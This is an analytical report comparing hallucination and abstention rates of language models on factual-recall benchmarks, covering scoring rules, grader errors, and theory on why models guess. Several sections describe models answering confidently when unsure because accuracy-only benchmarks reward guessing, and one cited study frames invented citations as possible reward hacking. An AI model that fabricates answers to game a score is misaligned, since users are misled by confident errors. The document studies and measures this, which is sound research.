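The SimpleQA Verified results that Haas and colleagues published in 2025 show large differences in how often models abstained. Here are five of the 13 models they tested, with the shares of wrong answers worked out from their figures:

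| Model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Attempted accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% | 55.9% | 55.6 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 5.4% | 53.8% | 52.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 54.1% | 28.3 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 10.2% | 32.0% | 57.8% | 24.2% | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 10.2% | 73.8% | 16.0% | 12.1% | 11.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 98.9% of the questions and Claude Opus 4 answered 35.5%. Their hallucination rates would be 98% and 20% by the AA-Omniscience formula. But slightly more than half of the answers each model gave were correct, so a user had no better reason to trust an answer from Claude, even though it abstained far more often.

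Claude may simply have known less, so this doesn't show that it was bad at choosing when to abstain. If it would have got 10% of the declined questions right, answering everything would have made its accuracy only 26%, so abstaining roughly doubled the accuracy of the answers it gave. If it would have got 54% of them right, the same share as for the questions it answered, it chose no better than chance.

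GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, two small models, got the same share of questions right. But GPT-5 Nano gave less than half as many wrong answers, because it declined many more questions. The share of its answers that were correct was twice as high, although most were still wrong.

The FACTS Parametric results from late 2025 also include pairs of models with similar accuracy. The wrong answers in this table include any that the grader couldn't classify:

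| Model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 22.2% | 1.4% |
| o3 | 57.0% | 41.1% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 31.0% | 13.3% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 33.2% | 36.9% | 29.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.5% | 55.5% | 14.0% |

GPT-5 gave 10 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, and only about one fewer right answer. Claude 4.5 Opus, by contrast, answered 16 more questions per 100 than its predecessor but gave no more right answers. Gemini 3 Pro had the best accuracy by a wide margin, but when it did not give the right answer, it nearly always gave a wrong one instead of declining to answer.

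### From 4.8 to 44 on AA-Omniscience

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* reported that all but three of the 36 models it tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score (right answers minus wrong ones), at 4.8. A program that declined every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth. Larger models were generally more accurate, but they did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

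Artificial Analysis doesn't always list the share of wrong answers, but that share equals accuracy minus the net score, both in percentages. The table uses this relation to fill in missing figures for the original benchmark. Because the published figures are rounded, the calculated shares can be off by about a point and the calculated hallucination rates by up to four points. The labels "high", "xhigh" and "max" are effort settings, which control how much reasoning a model does before it answers.

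| Date | Model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% | 4.8 |
| Nov 2025 | GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 41% | 5% | 88% | 13 |
| Mar–Apr 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 55% | 22% | 23% | 49% | 33 |
| Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
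| Sep 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% | 43 |

Gemini 3 Pro took the lead shortly after the launch. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributes its score mainly to its accuracy, which was 14 points higher than that of Grok 4, previously one of the two most accurate models. Its hallucination rate was still 88% because it rarely declined to answer a question.

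Gemini 3.1 Pro then gave about half as many wrong answers as Gemini 3 Pro, with almost the same accuracy. In March 2026 Artificial Analysis listed an accuracy of 56% for Gemini 3 Pro, slightly higher than first reported, and 55% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The new model left about 23% of the questions unanswered or only partly answered, compared with about 5% for the old one. This is one of the largest changes in abstention between successive versions of a frontier model, and it is directly relevant to whether models can recognise their own errors.

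Gemini 3.1 Pro declined only 2% of the questions in Epoch AI's run of SimpleQA Verified, a smaller share than on AA-Omniscience. The questions differ, but AA-Omniscience's prompt, which encourages models to admit ignorance, probably explains much of the gap.

Other developers produced models with much lower hallucination rates, but those models often had lower accuracy too. In the April 24, 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a version of xAI's Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate, 17%. It was not among the top three by net score, and GPT-5.5 was third with 20, so the Grok model can't have got more than about 32% of the questions right. GPT-5.5 got 57% right but gave wrong answers to most of the rest.

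By September, GPT-6 Astra had the best net score, 44 at high effort. It scored 43 at xhigh, so more reasoning brought no visible gain. Claude Fable 5.1 also scored 43.

Most of the progress between Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude Fable 5.1 came from greater knowledge. Right answers rose from 36% to 67% of all questions, while wrong answers fell only from 31% to 24%. The hallucination rate rose because Fable 5.1 left fewer questions unanswered, so comparing hallucination rates alone would make the newer model look worse.

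### Version 1.1 and the results of November 2026

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1 of the benchmark, with 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company dropped questions so easy that they didn't distinguish between models, removed the 600 it had published with the first version, added new ones and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. Version 1.1 uses GPT-5.6 Luna as the grader, whereas Jackson and colleagues used a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

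The company warns against comparing scores from the two versions and says most models score lower on the new one. Claude Fable 5.1's score rose from 43 to 46 at what appears to be the same setting, but this is not evidence that the model improved.

In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, as of November 1, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Carbon's hallucination rate was 11%. Its accuracy follows from these two figures:

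accuracy = (net score + hallucination rate) / (1 + hallucination rate) = (0.54 + 0.11) / 1.11 = 0.586.

For Fable 5.1, the company lists an accuracy of 68%, which gives the other figures directly.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58–59% | 4–5% | 36–38% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |

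Fable 5.1 got about 10 more questions right per 100 than Carbon, but it also got about 17 more wrong. Leaving aside partly right answers, about 7% of the answers Carbon gave were wrong, compared with 24% of Fable's. These results are the clearest evidence so far that two leading models behave very differently when they don't know an answer.

The eight-point gap in net score is too large to be due to chance. With 3,000 questions, the 95% margin of error is about ±2 points for Carbon and ±3 for Fable. The two-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 is much less certain. Fable's label also includes "default fallback", and an entry for the earlier Fable 5 names Opus 4.8 as its fallback. This suggests that another model answers some of the questions, so the figures may not describe Fable 5.1 alone.

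Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model, had an even lower hallucination rate of 4% on high effort. It wasn't among the top three by net score, so it can't have scored more than 46, and its accuracy was at most about 49%. Per 100 questions, it therefore gave at least 9 fewer right answers than Carbon and at most 3 fewer wrong ones.

Press reports have confused these measures. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, but Carbon led on net score, and Argon had the lower hallucination rate. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) conflicts with Artificial Analysis, which listed Carbon's rate as 11%. Voss may have used Argon's figure by mistake, or a later update.

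The November 1 results also came before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. By late November, thezvi had compared that model with Claude Fable 5.2, the successor to Fable 5.1, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

### Grading errors

A language model grades the answers in all three benchmarks, and its decisions can affect the results. To find difficult cases, Haas and colleagues had the original SimpleQA grader mark each answer ten times at a temperature of 2, then reviewed the answers whose grades varied most. Many of the disputes concerned numbers. For example, the grader marked 8,333 wrong for the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019, where the answer key had 8,282.

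SimpleQA Verified gives the grader an accepted range for each numerical answer, here 8,199 to 8,365. Counts of up to 50 generally have to be exact, medium-sized quantities have a margin of about 1%, and very large ones about 5%. These ranges and the rules about sources noticeably affected scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 rose from 54.0 to 58.4 as the researchers removed or corrected disputed questions and added the ranges.

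The AA-Omniscience grading instructions that Jackson and colleagues published in 2025 are inconsistent about numbers. Under one rule, "100.2 million" is correct when the answer key is "100 million", but in one example "28.1 million" is only partly right when the key is 28. In another example, "1.5" is wrong when the full version number is 1.5.0, even though the instructions describe that answer as correct but incomplete.

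Such decisions matter because a partly right answer is not penalized in the net score and gives a lower hallucination rate than a wrong one. Partly right answers are also not rare. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku got 16% of the questions right and about 22% wrong, leaving 62% unanswered or partly right. No model declined more than 58% of the questions, so at least about 4% of Haiku's replies must have been partly right. The "unanswered or partly right" column in the tables above therefore overstates how often models abstained.

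Faulty questions matter more as models make fewer errors. Carbon was marked wrong on about 137 of the 3,000 questions. If the answer key were wrong on 30 of those, and Carbon gave the true answer each time, more than a fifth of its apparent errors would be correct answers. The same 30 questions would account for less than 5% of Fable's apparent errors.

Published tables can also contain mistakes. In March 2026 Artificial Analysis listed a hallucination rate of 0% for the reasoning versions of Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude 4 Opus. These figures are probably errors, because they would mean that the two models gave almost no wrong answers, and Claude 4.1 Opus had a rate of about 49% in the launch results.

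The choice of grader seems to matter less. FACTS Parametric averages three grades from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that might favour other Google models. But when the team replaced this single grader with a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Grok 4, the models ranked in the same order. This supports the ranking but does not show that every grade is right.

### Questions chosen because models fail them

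All three teams selected difficult questions, so the error rates overstate how often models are wrong on ordinary ones. FACTS Parametric starts with questions that reflect what people want to know, but it discards every question that any of five open models could answer. Gemini 3 Pro's 22% rate of wrong answers on this set is therefore not an estimate of how often it gives its users wrong answers.

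Selection can also disadvantage particular models. If researchers keep questions because a model got them wrong, the final set contains too many questions that the model missed through bad luck. GPT-4o, one of the three models that Haas and colleagues used to select questions, scored 3.5 points lower in F1 on SimpleQA Verified than on the original set. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which share a developer with another of the three, scored 4.0 and 4.4 points lower. All three drops are statistically significant.

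The evidence for this effect is mixed, because Gemini 2.0 Flash was also one of the models used to select questions and the Gemini 2.5 models' scores hardly changed. FACTS Parametric reduces the risk by selecting questions with open models that are not in its main results. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in AA-Omniscience, which is that GPT-5 wrote and filtered the questions, so their structure and wording may suit models from the same family.

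Keeping only the questions that models are marked wrong on also tends to keep those with faulty answer keys. Suppose the key is wrong for 30 of 1,000 questions, and a model gives the true answer to those 30 and to half of the rest. The grader will mark the 30 wrong, so keeping only the model's apparent failures leaves 515 questions, and the share with faulty keys rises from 3% to almost 6%. Careful checking afterwards can undo this. Haas and colleagues removed 145 (12%) of their remaining 1,218 questions when they compared sources.

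Difficult questions can also make a model's confidence look less informative. Mixing easy and hard questions can raise AUROC, so removing the easy ones can lower it even though the model hasn't changed. A benchmark of hard questions tests the distinctions that matter for long-tail facts, but it gives little evidence of how well a model separates those facts from common knowledge.

### The missing forced-answer runs

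None of the published AA-Omniscience results for these models include forced-answer accuracy, the accuracy a model would have if it had to answer every question. Without it, nobody can tell how often a model abstains on questions it would have answered correctly.

If Carbon had to answer every question, its accuracy could range from about 59%, if all the additional answers were wrong, to about 95%, if they were all right. The range for Fable 5.1 is 68% to 78%. Fable gave more right answers, but the ranges overlap, so the results don't show which model knows more.

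The utility cost of Carbon's caution is just as uncertain. This table shows three possibilities, treating all the questions that it didn't answer fully as abstentions:

| Share of these questions Carbon would get right if forced to answer | Forced-answer accuracy | Right answers lost by abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 3% |
| 25% | 68% | 14% |
| 50% | 77% | 24% |

In the first case, Carbon declines almost only questions it would get wrong. In the last case, it avoids many errors but withholds about a quarter of the right answers it could give. The published results are the same in all three cases.

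Comparing Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro partly substitutes for a forced-answer run. Gemini 3 Pro answered nearly everything, so its accuracy was close to its forced-answer accuracy. If Gemini 3.1 Pro knew the same facts, declining to answer let it avoid about half the errors while losing very few right answers. But Gemini 3.1 Pro may have learned more facts and declined to answer some it knew, which a forced-answer run would reveal.

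Getting a model to answer questions it would otherwise decline takes little more than a different prompt, like the guessing-game instruction that almost eliminated abstention in Epoch AI's test. Comparing the model's answers under that prompt with its answers when it was allowed to abstain would show which of the declined questions it could have answered correctly.

Outside researchers could do the same with the AA-Omniscience questions that Artificial Analysis has published. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions correlated at 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average. Gemini 4 Carbon would be harder for them to test at first because Google initially offered access only to organisations working on cyber defence, according to Tom's Hardware.

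## Why models guess: statistical limits and scoring rules

If changing the prompt can make a model answer questions it would otherwise decline, its abstention rate depends on its threshold for answering as well as on what it can recall. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain why that threshold is usually so low. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI.

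They argue that learning to predict text leaves a base model prone to false statements about rare facts, even if its training data contain no errors. In their view, post-training could teach the model to decline such questions, but most tests developers use to compare models score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing raises the score.

### Facts seen once

The argument about text prediction extends a theorem from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which appeared in its final form in 2024. It concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as who had a tuna sandwich at which café last Tuesday. With high probability,

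hallucination rate ≥ share of training facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − small corrections.

The hallucination rate here is the share of the model's statements that are false when it writes without a prompt. Miscalibration here describes the model's whole output, not its confidence scores. The corrections shrink as the training set grows and as false statements increasingly outnumber true ones.

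Suppose a training set contains 1,000 birthday announcements, and 200 of them are about people who appear only once. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20% of new announcements would be about people the training set doesn't mention. If a model's output resembles real text, about 20% of the announcements it generates must therefore give birthdays that aren't in the training set. Nothing in the training set separates the true dates from the false ones, and each person has 364 false dates and one true one, so nearly all of that 20% will be false.

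The theorem does not explain errors about facts that appear several times in the training data. Kalai and Vempala note that these facts probably include references to books and articles, since authors and publishers advertise them in many places. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, so they must have another cause, such as a model's limited capacity.

Under the same assumptions about the world, Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved that any model that gives some probability to statements from outside its training data will very likely hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data alone won't eliminate the problem.

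### From writing to classifying

Kalai and colleagues generalised the 2023 result by comparing writing with an easier task, which is deciding whether a given statement is valid. Their imaginary test for this task draws half its statements from true text and half at random from all plausible errors. A language model can take the test without further training. It counts a statement as valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. Then

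error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when classifying − V/E − δ,

where V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, compares how often statements above the 1/E threshold occur in the model's output and in real text. It is the difference between the two shares.

Pretraining tends to make δ small because, if δ were large, rescaling the probabilities of the statements above the threshold would reduce the training penalty. Nakkiran and colleagues give much the same explanation for semantic calibration.

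To check the bound for one birthday, suppose the training text never mentions a certain person, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as invalid. It is wrong only about the true date, which makes up half of the test, so the classification error is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is therefore 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

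Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

For a whole set of arbitrary facts, the reduction leads back to facts seen once. Let s be the share of the N training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

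where E is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. If s is 20%, N is a billion and δ is 0, a model asked for birthdays must be wrong at least 18.9% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also proved that a calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20%, so the bound is nearly as high as it could be. With only a million examples it drops to 7.7%, because the correction for chance is much larger.

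### Assumptions and the way out

The birthday result rests on these assumptions:

- The training text contains no false statements.
- The right answer to each question is a random choice from the possible answers, and no other fact helps to predict it.
- Each answer has only one wording, such as a date in a fixed format.
- Users ask the same questions as the training text contains, in the same proportions.
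- The model writes only plausible text, never gibberish.
- The model is calibrated as a predictor of text, so δ is small.

Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors if the training text is unreliable, answers have several wordings, or users ask different questions. There would be fewer errors if the facts followed a pattern, because the model could work them out.

The assumption about δ matters most, because a model that abstains doesn't satisfy it. Suppose the model in the birthday example always replies "I don't know", which counts as valid, while its training text always gives a date. The model makes no errors, but all its output is above the threshold and none of the training text is, so δ is 1. The bound becomes 1 − 2/364 − 1, which is negative and so places no limit on the error rate.

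Pretraining penalises this model heavily for failing to predict the dates. Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text wouldn't solve the problem, since a good predictor would still give a date as often as the text does. Post-training can teach a model to abstain because it doesn't have to reward accurate prediction of text. Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Their example is a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else.

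The birthday bound also covers only some of the errors today's models make. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts they tested but often failed to recall them. A stored fact isn't unknowable in the theorem's sense. The general reduction still applies to such errors, which Kalai and colleagues would attribute to a poor model, but it doesn't predict how common they are.

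### When guessing pays

For post-training, the argument depends on how tests score an abstention. Plain accuracy gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so guessing scores higher on average than abstaining whenever p is above 0.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine scored answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real users from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest that a reply admitting ignorance might score 3 or 4, while a fair reply containing factual errors scores 5 or 6.

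The benchmarks for factual recall have higher thresholds. The AA-Omniscience net score subtracts a point for each error, so an answer with probability p of being correct earns p − (1 − p) points on average, which is positive if p is above 0.5.

Under F1, which SimpleQA uses, the threshold depends on the model's score so far. Suppose a model has given R right answers to the A questions it answered, out of N in total. Its F1 is 2R/(N + A). If it answers one more question, its expected F1 is 2(R + p)/(N + A + 1). This is an improvement if

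p > R/(N + A),

which is half the current F1. At Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 of 55.6 on SimpleQA Verified, it pays to give any answer with more than a 28% chance of being right. The threshold can never exceed 50%, however good the model is.

Artificial Analysis includes AA-Omniscience in version 5 of its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests, but doesn't use the net score there. Accuracy has a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate (1 minus the hallucination rate) has a weight of 5%. If a is the share of questions answered correctly and h is the hallucination rate, the model earns

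10a + 5(1 − h)

points out of a possible 15. Answering a small extra share of the questions, x, adds 10px to the first term. It also raises the hallucination rate by x(1 − p + hp)/(1 − a), because wrong answers add to the errors and right ones leave fewer questions to divide them by. The gain is larger than the loss if

p > 1 / (1 + 2(1 − a) − h).

For a model with 58% right and 5% wrong, roughly the figures for Gemini 4 Carbon, h is 0.12 and the threshold is 0.58.

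Unlike the net score, the formula can penalize correct answers from accurate models that also make many errors. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% of questions right and 22% wrong, which puts the threshold above 1, so even an answer that is certain to be right lowers its score. If Fable kept its errors and correctly answered every question it had left unanswered or only partly answered, its score would fall from 8.4 to 7.8, because all its remaining failures would be wrong answers.

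| Scoring rule | Confidence above which guessing pays |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0% |
| F1, for a model scoring 55.6 | 28% |
| Net score | 50% |
| Intelligence Index v5, for a model with 58% right and 5% wrong | 58% |

A developer who wants a high Index score still has reasons to encourage guessing. HLE-Diamond, a set of difficult academic questions, also has a weight of 10% and gives credit only for right answers.

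### Confidence targets

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing the threshold and stating it in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. Answering pays if

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0,

which simplifies to p > t. An error costs 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The 2025 paper gives 2 points for 75%, which is a slip.) Some examinations have long penalised wrong answers in this way, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, and candidates know the rule in advance.

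When a benchmark states its penalty for wrong answers, the same model can do well under any of the penalties by adjusting how often it abstains. Otherwise, a model that often abstains will do better under one scoring rule and a model that usually guesses under another. Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to adopt stated penalties, because they doubt that a few separate hallucination tests could outweigh the many tests that reward guessing.

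"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses the term "behavioural calibration" for the ideal response to instructions that set a confidence target t. For every value of t, the model answers when its chance of being right is above t and otherwise abstains. Researchers can check this by comparing the rates of right and wrong answers at several targets, without asking the model for a percentage.

Behavioural calibration doesn't require good discrimination, as two of the earlier invented models show. Both are perfectly calibrated, but Model A gives all 100 of its answers 60% confidence, while Model B gives half of them 90% and half 30%. Suppose both follow the stated targets perfectly:

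| Model | Target 50%, error costs 1 point | Target 75%, error costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| A | Answers 100 questions, scores 20 | Answers none, scores 0 |
| B | Answers 50 questions, scores 40 | Answers 50 questions, scores 30 |

Both models respond correctly to the incentives. B scores higher because its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, an ability that no scoring rule could give A.

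### Two small OpenAI models

To illustrate how accuracy rewards guessing, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

The older model, o4-mini, has accuracy two points higher than the newer one but gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. Its net score is much lower, at −51 against −4. Its F1 would also be lower, at 24 against 30, so SimpleQA's own measure already ranks the more cautious model higher here.

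*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the work, repeats the comparison and adds a run in which both models were instructed to make their best guess. The newer model is listed there as GPT-5-mini.

| Model and instructions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
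| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When both models guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate, so its lower accuracy in the ordinary run was due to abstaining rather than to less knowledge.

The last run also nearly measures forced-answer accuracy, which is missing for AA-Omniscience. By abstaining, GPT-5-mini avoided 73% of its errors but lost 27% of its right answers. If the model would have given the same answers in both runs, its decisions to abstain correspond to an AUROC of about 0.73, which is much better than chance.

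### Stating the penalty to frontier models

The 2026 paper also tests a simple way to reduce errors. The researchers asked each SimpleQA question twice and had the same model judge whether the answers agreed. If so, they kept the first answer; otherwise, they replaced it with "I don't know". The shares of wrong answers below are accuracy minus net score, so they may be off by a point because of rounding.

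| Model | Right | Wrong | Right after check | Wrong after check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude. It also lowered accuracy for all four, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

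Kalai and colleagues then stated the scoring rule in each question. When errors carried no penalty, the prompt told the models never to abstain, and the check chose the better of the two answers instead. The check then raised every model's accuracy slightly. It also improved every model's score at penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points, so it no longer looked harmful under any of the rules.

Stating the scoring rule changed the models' behaviour even without the check. When the prompt mentioned a penalty of 1 point, GPT-5's net score rose from 5 to 18 and Grok 4's from 2 to 22. Telling Claude to guess because there was no penalty raised its accuracy from 37% to 46%, so its usual caution had been withholding about a fifth of the right answers it could give.

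But the models didn't adjust enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to decline every question. They still answered many questions on which their chance of being right was below the stated target. This experiment changed only the prompt, so it doesn't show how a model would behave if it were trained with such penalties.

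### Objections to the account

*Incentives or Ontology?*, a rebuttal from December 2025, argues that a model never chooses between guessing and abstaining, because it only computes the next token, and that incentives can change the style of what it writes but not the fact that it always writes something. This is true of how models work, but it doesn't refute the explanation based on incentives, because "I don't know" is also a series of tokens, and training or a prompt can make it more likely. Whether or not the model was choosing, an instruction to guess cut GPT-5-mini's abstention rate from 63.2% to 1.5%.

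A more serious objection is that the 2025 paper doesn't measure how much incentives matter. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that the earlier paper gives both a lack of knowledge and a reward for guessing as causes, but doesn't separate them by experiment. The 2026 study is designed to separate them by comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. A model is about equally unable to answer either kind, but the honest reply to each is different.

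The link between benchmarks and training is also partly an inference. The survey of ten benchmarks shows that guessing would improve a model's scores, and Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use such scores to choose data, training methods and finished models. They don't show how much guessing this practice has caused. OpenAI released a model that declined half of SimpleQA's questions and scored lower on accuracy than its predecessor, so developers can resist the pressure to make models guess.

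Even if incentives fully explain why models answer when they are unsure, they explain only the confidence threshold for answering, not how well a model's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. That ranking determines how many right answers the model loses when the threshold rises. OpenAI points out that calibration takes much less computation than accuracy, and that a small model can identify its limits more easily than a larger one. A model with no knowledge of Māori can decline every question in Māori, while one with a little has to assess each answer. But the kind of calibration that takes the least computation is Model A's, which needs only an estimate of its overall accuracy and can't be used to pick out errors.

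In a small 2026 experiment, Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with penalties for errors, and the results fit this distinction. The training made the model more cautious, but withholding the original model's low-confidence answers gave a better score.

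## Whether models can tell their errors from their knowledge

If a model's confidence can't separate its errors from its knowledge, making it more cautious will always cost right answers. Yona and colleagues conjecture that today's models are in this position and that the problem may be fundamental. Their argument has four parts:

- A model that avoids errors by declining to answer needs confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones.
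- The confidence signals that researchers can extract from models separate them too weakly.
- Models have become more reliable mostly by learning more facts, and much less by recognising which facts they lack.
- A model that declines often enough to remove most of its errors must therefore withhold many right answers.

Taken strictly, the conjecture is that models can't separate truths from errors perfectly. This is very likely true, since one misconception that a model always repeats is enough to prevent perfect separation. But a model with an AUROC of 0.99 would also separate them imperfectly, and it would lose few right answers when cutting errors. The size of that loss is what matters in practice. In Yona and colleagues' simulation, cutting errors from 25% to 5% of all questions meant losing about half of the right answers. Results from 2026 can be used to test whether real models lose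 as large a share.

### Other ways to remove an error

The need for discrimination follows directly from how abstention works, since declining at random removes right and wrong answers in the same proportion.

But a model can also stop making an error by learning the fact or by recalling it if it's already stored. Yona and colleagues accept that learning more facts helps and want that work to continue. Better recall may help just as much. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, reasoning before answering eliminated more than half of GPT-5's and Gemini 3 Pro's recall failures. The models didn't have to decline any questions to achieve this, so the trade-off between errors and right answers isn't fixed.

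Yona and colleagues also cite mathematical limits. Banerjee and colleagues (2025) and Xu and colleagues (2024) proved that no computable model can verify every truth or learn every true function. Their proofs use the halting problem, the result that no program can predict for every program whether it will finish, and diagonalisation, a way to construct a case on which every program in a list fails. Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) proved that reducing hallucinations below a critical level requires drastically reducing the variety of a model's output.

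These results show that no model can be right about everything, but they don't show how much a model loses by abstaining on factoid questions. Researchers have to measure that in real models.

### Estimating discrimination from abstentions

Yona and colleagues argue that discrimination is too weak, but their evidence is mainly published AUROC values of 0.70 to 0.85 for models from 2023 and 2024, so newer models might do better.

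Published counts of right and wrong answers allow a rough check. Any rule for withholding answers is a confidence score with two values, high for the answers it keeps and low for the rest. If r is the share of right answers that the rule keeps and w the share of wrong ones, the receiver operating characteristic curve has a single point between its two ends. Joining the points with straight lines gives

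AUROC = (1 + r − w) / 2.

This gives 0.81 for the invented Model B, which kept 75% of its right answers and 12.5% of its wrong ones. Counting pairs gives the same result.

Applying the formula to Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA check, which withheld an answer if a second attempt disagreed with it, gives these estimates:

| Model | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
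| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 32% | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 32% | 0.77 |
| Grok 4 | 73% | 32% | 0.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92% | 67% | 0.63 |

None of these values is better than those for older models, which supports Yona and colleagues. But asking twice is a crude test because it can't distinguish an answer that a model gives 95% of the time from one it gives 70% of the time. A finer score would usually raise the AUROC. Claude had also declined about a third of the questions before the check, so it may already have avoided the errors that were easiest to detect.

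### Probes that fail on new questions

Yona and colleagues argue that models often lack the information needed to identify their errors. If so, weak confidence scores are not due only to the methods used to extract them.

Yona and colleagues draw part of their evidence from probes trained on a model's hidden states. If a model had one internal marker for truth, a probe that found it on one set of questions should also work on others. They cite four papers, including *LLMs Know More Than They Show* by Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), as showing that probes generalise poorly.

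Poor generalisation fits their explanation, but it doesn't establish that the information is missing, because a model might represent different kinds of error in different ways. Suppose one pattern appears in its hidden states when it confuses two basketball players, and another when it misremembers a birthday. A probe trained only on birthdays would miss the first pattern. Yona and colleagues also cite Orgad and colleagues in support of the opposite view, that models contain a usable signal that current methods are too crude to extract.

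More recent probes have transferred better, though unevenly. Xi and colleagues' probe did well on some question sets it wasn't trained on, but poorly on the long-tail questions in SimpleQA Verified. The poor result matters most for the conjecture, because Yona and colleagues are concerned with long-tail questions. A developer could train separate probes for common types of question, but rare facts can't easily be grouped into types with thousands of graded examples each.

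### Errors made with certainty

Some errors would pass any confidence threshold. *HACK: Hallucinations Along Certainty and Knowledge Axes* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) classifies hallucinations by how certain the model is and whether it has the relevant knowledge. The most troublesome are those a model makes with high certainty even though it has the knowledge to answer correctly.

When a model gives the same wrong answer on every attempt, no rule based on agreement between attempts can withhold that answer without also withholding every right one. Yona and colleagues take such errors as further evidence that the model lacks the information to identify its errors.

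How many right answers a model must give up to avoid errors depends on how often it is completely certain of a wrong answer. For example, a model might get 70 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong. If it is completely certain of 3 of the wrong answers, a confidence threshold could in principle remove the other 27. If it is completely certain of 15, no threshold can bring its errors below 15% of the questions without also removing every right answer.

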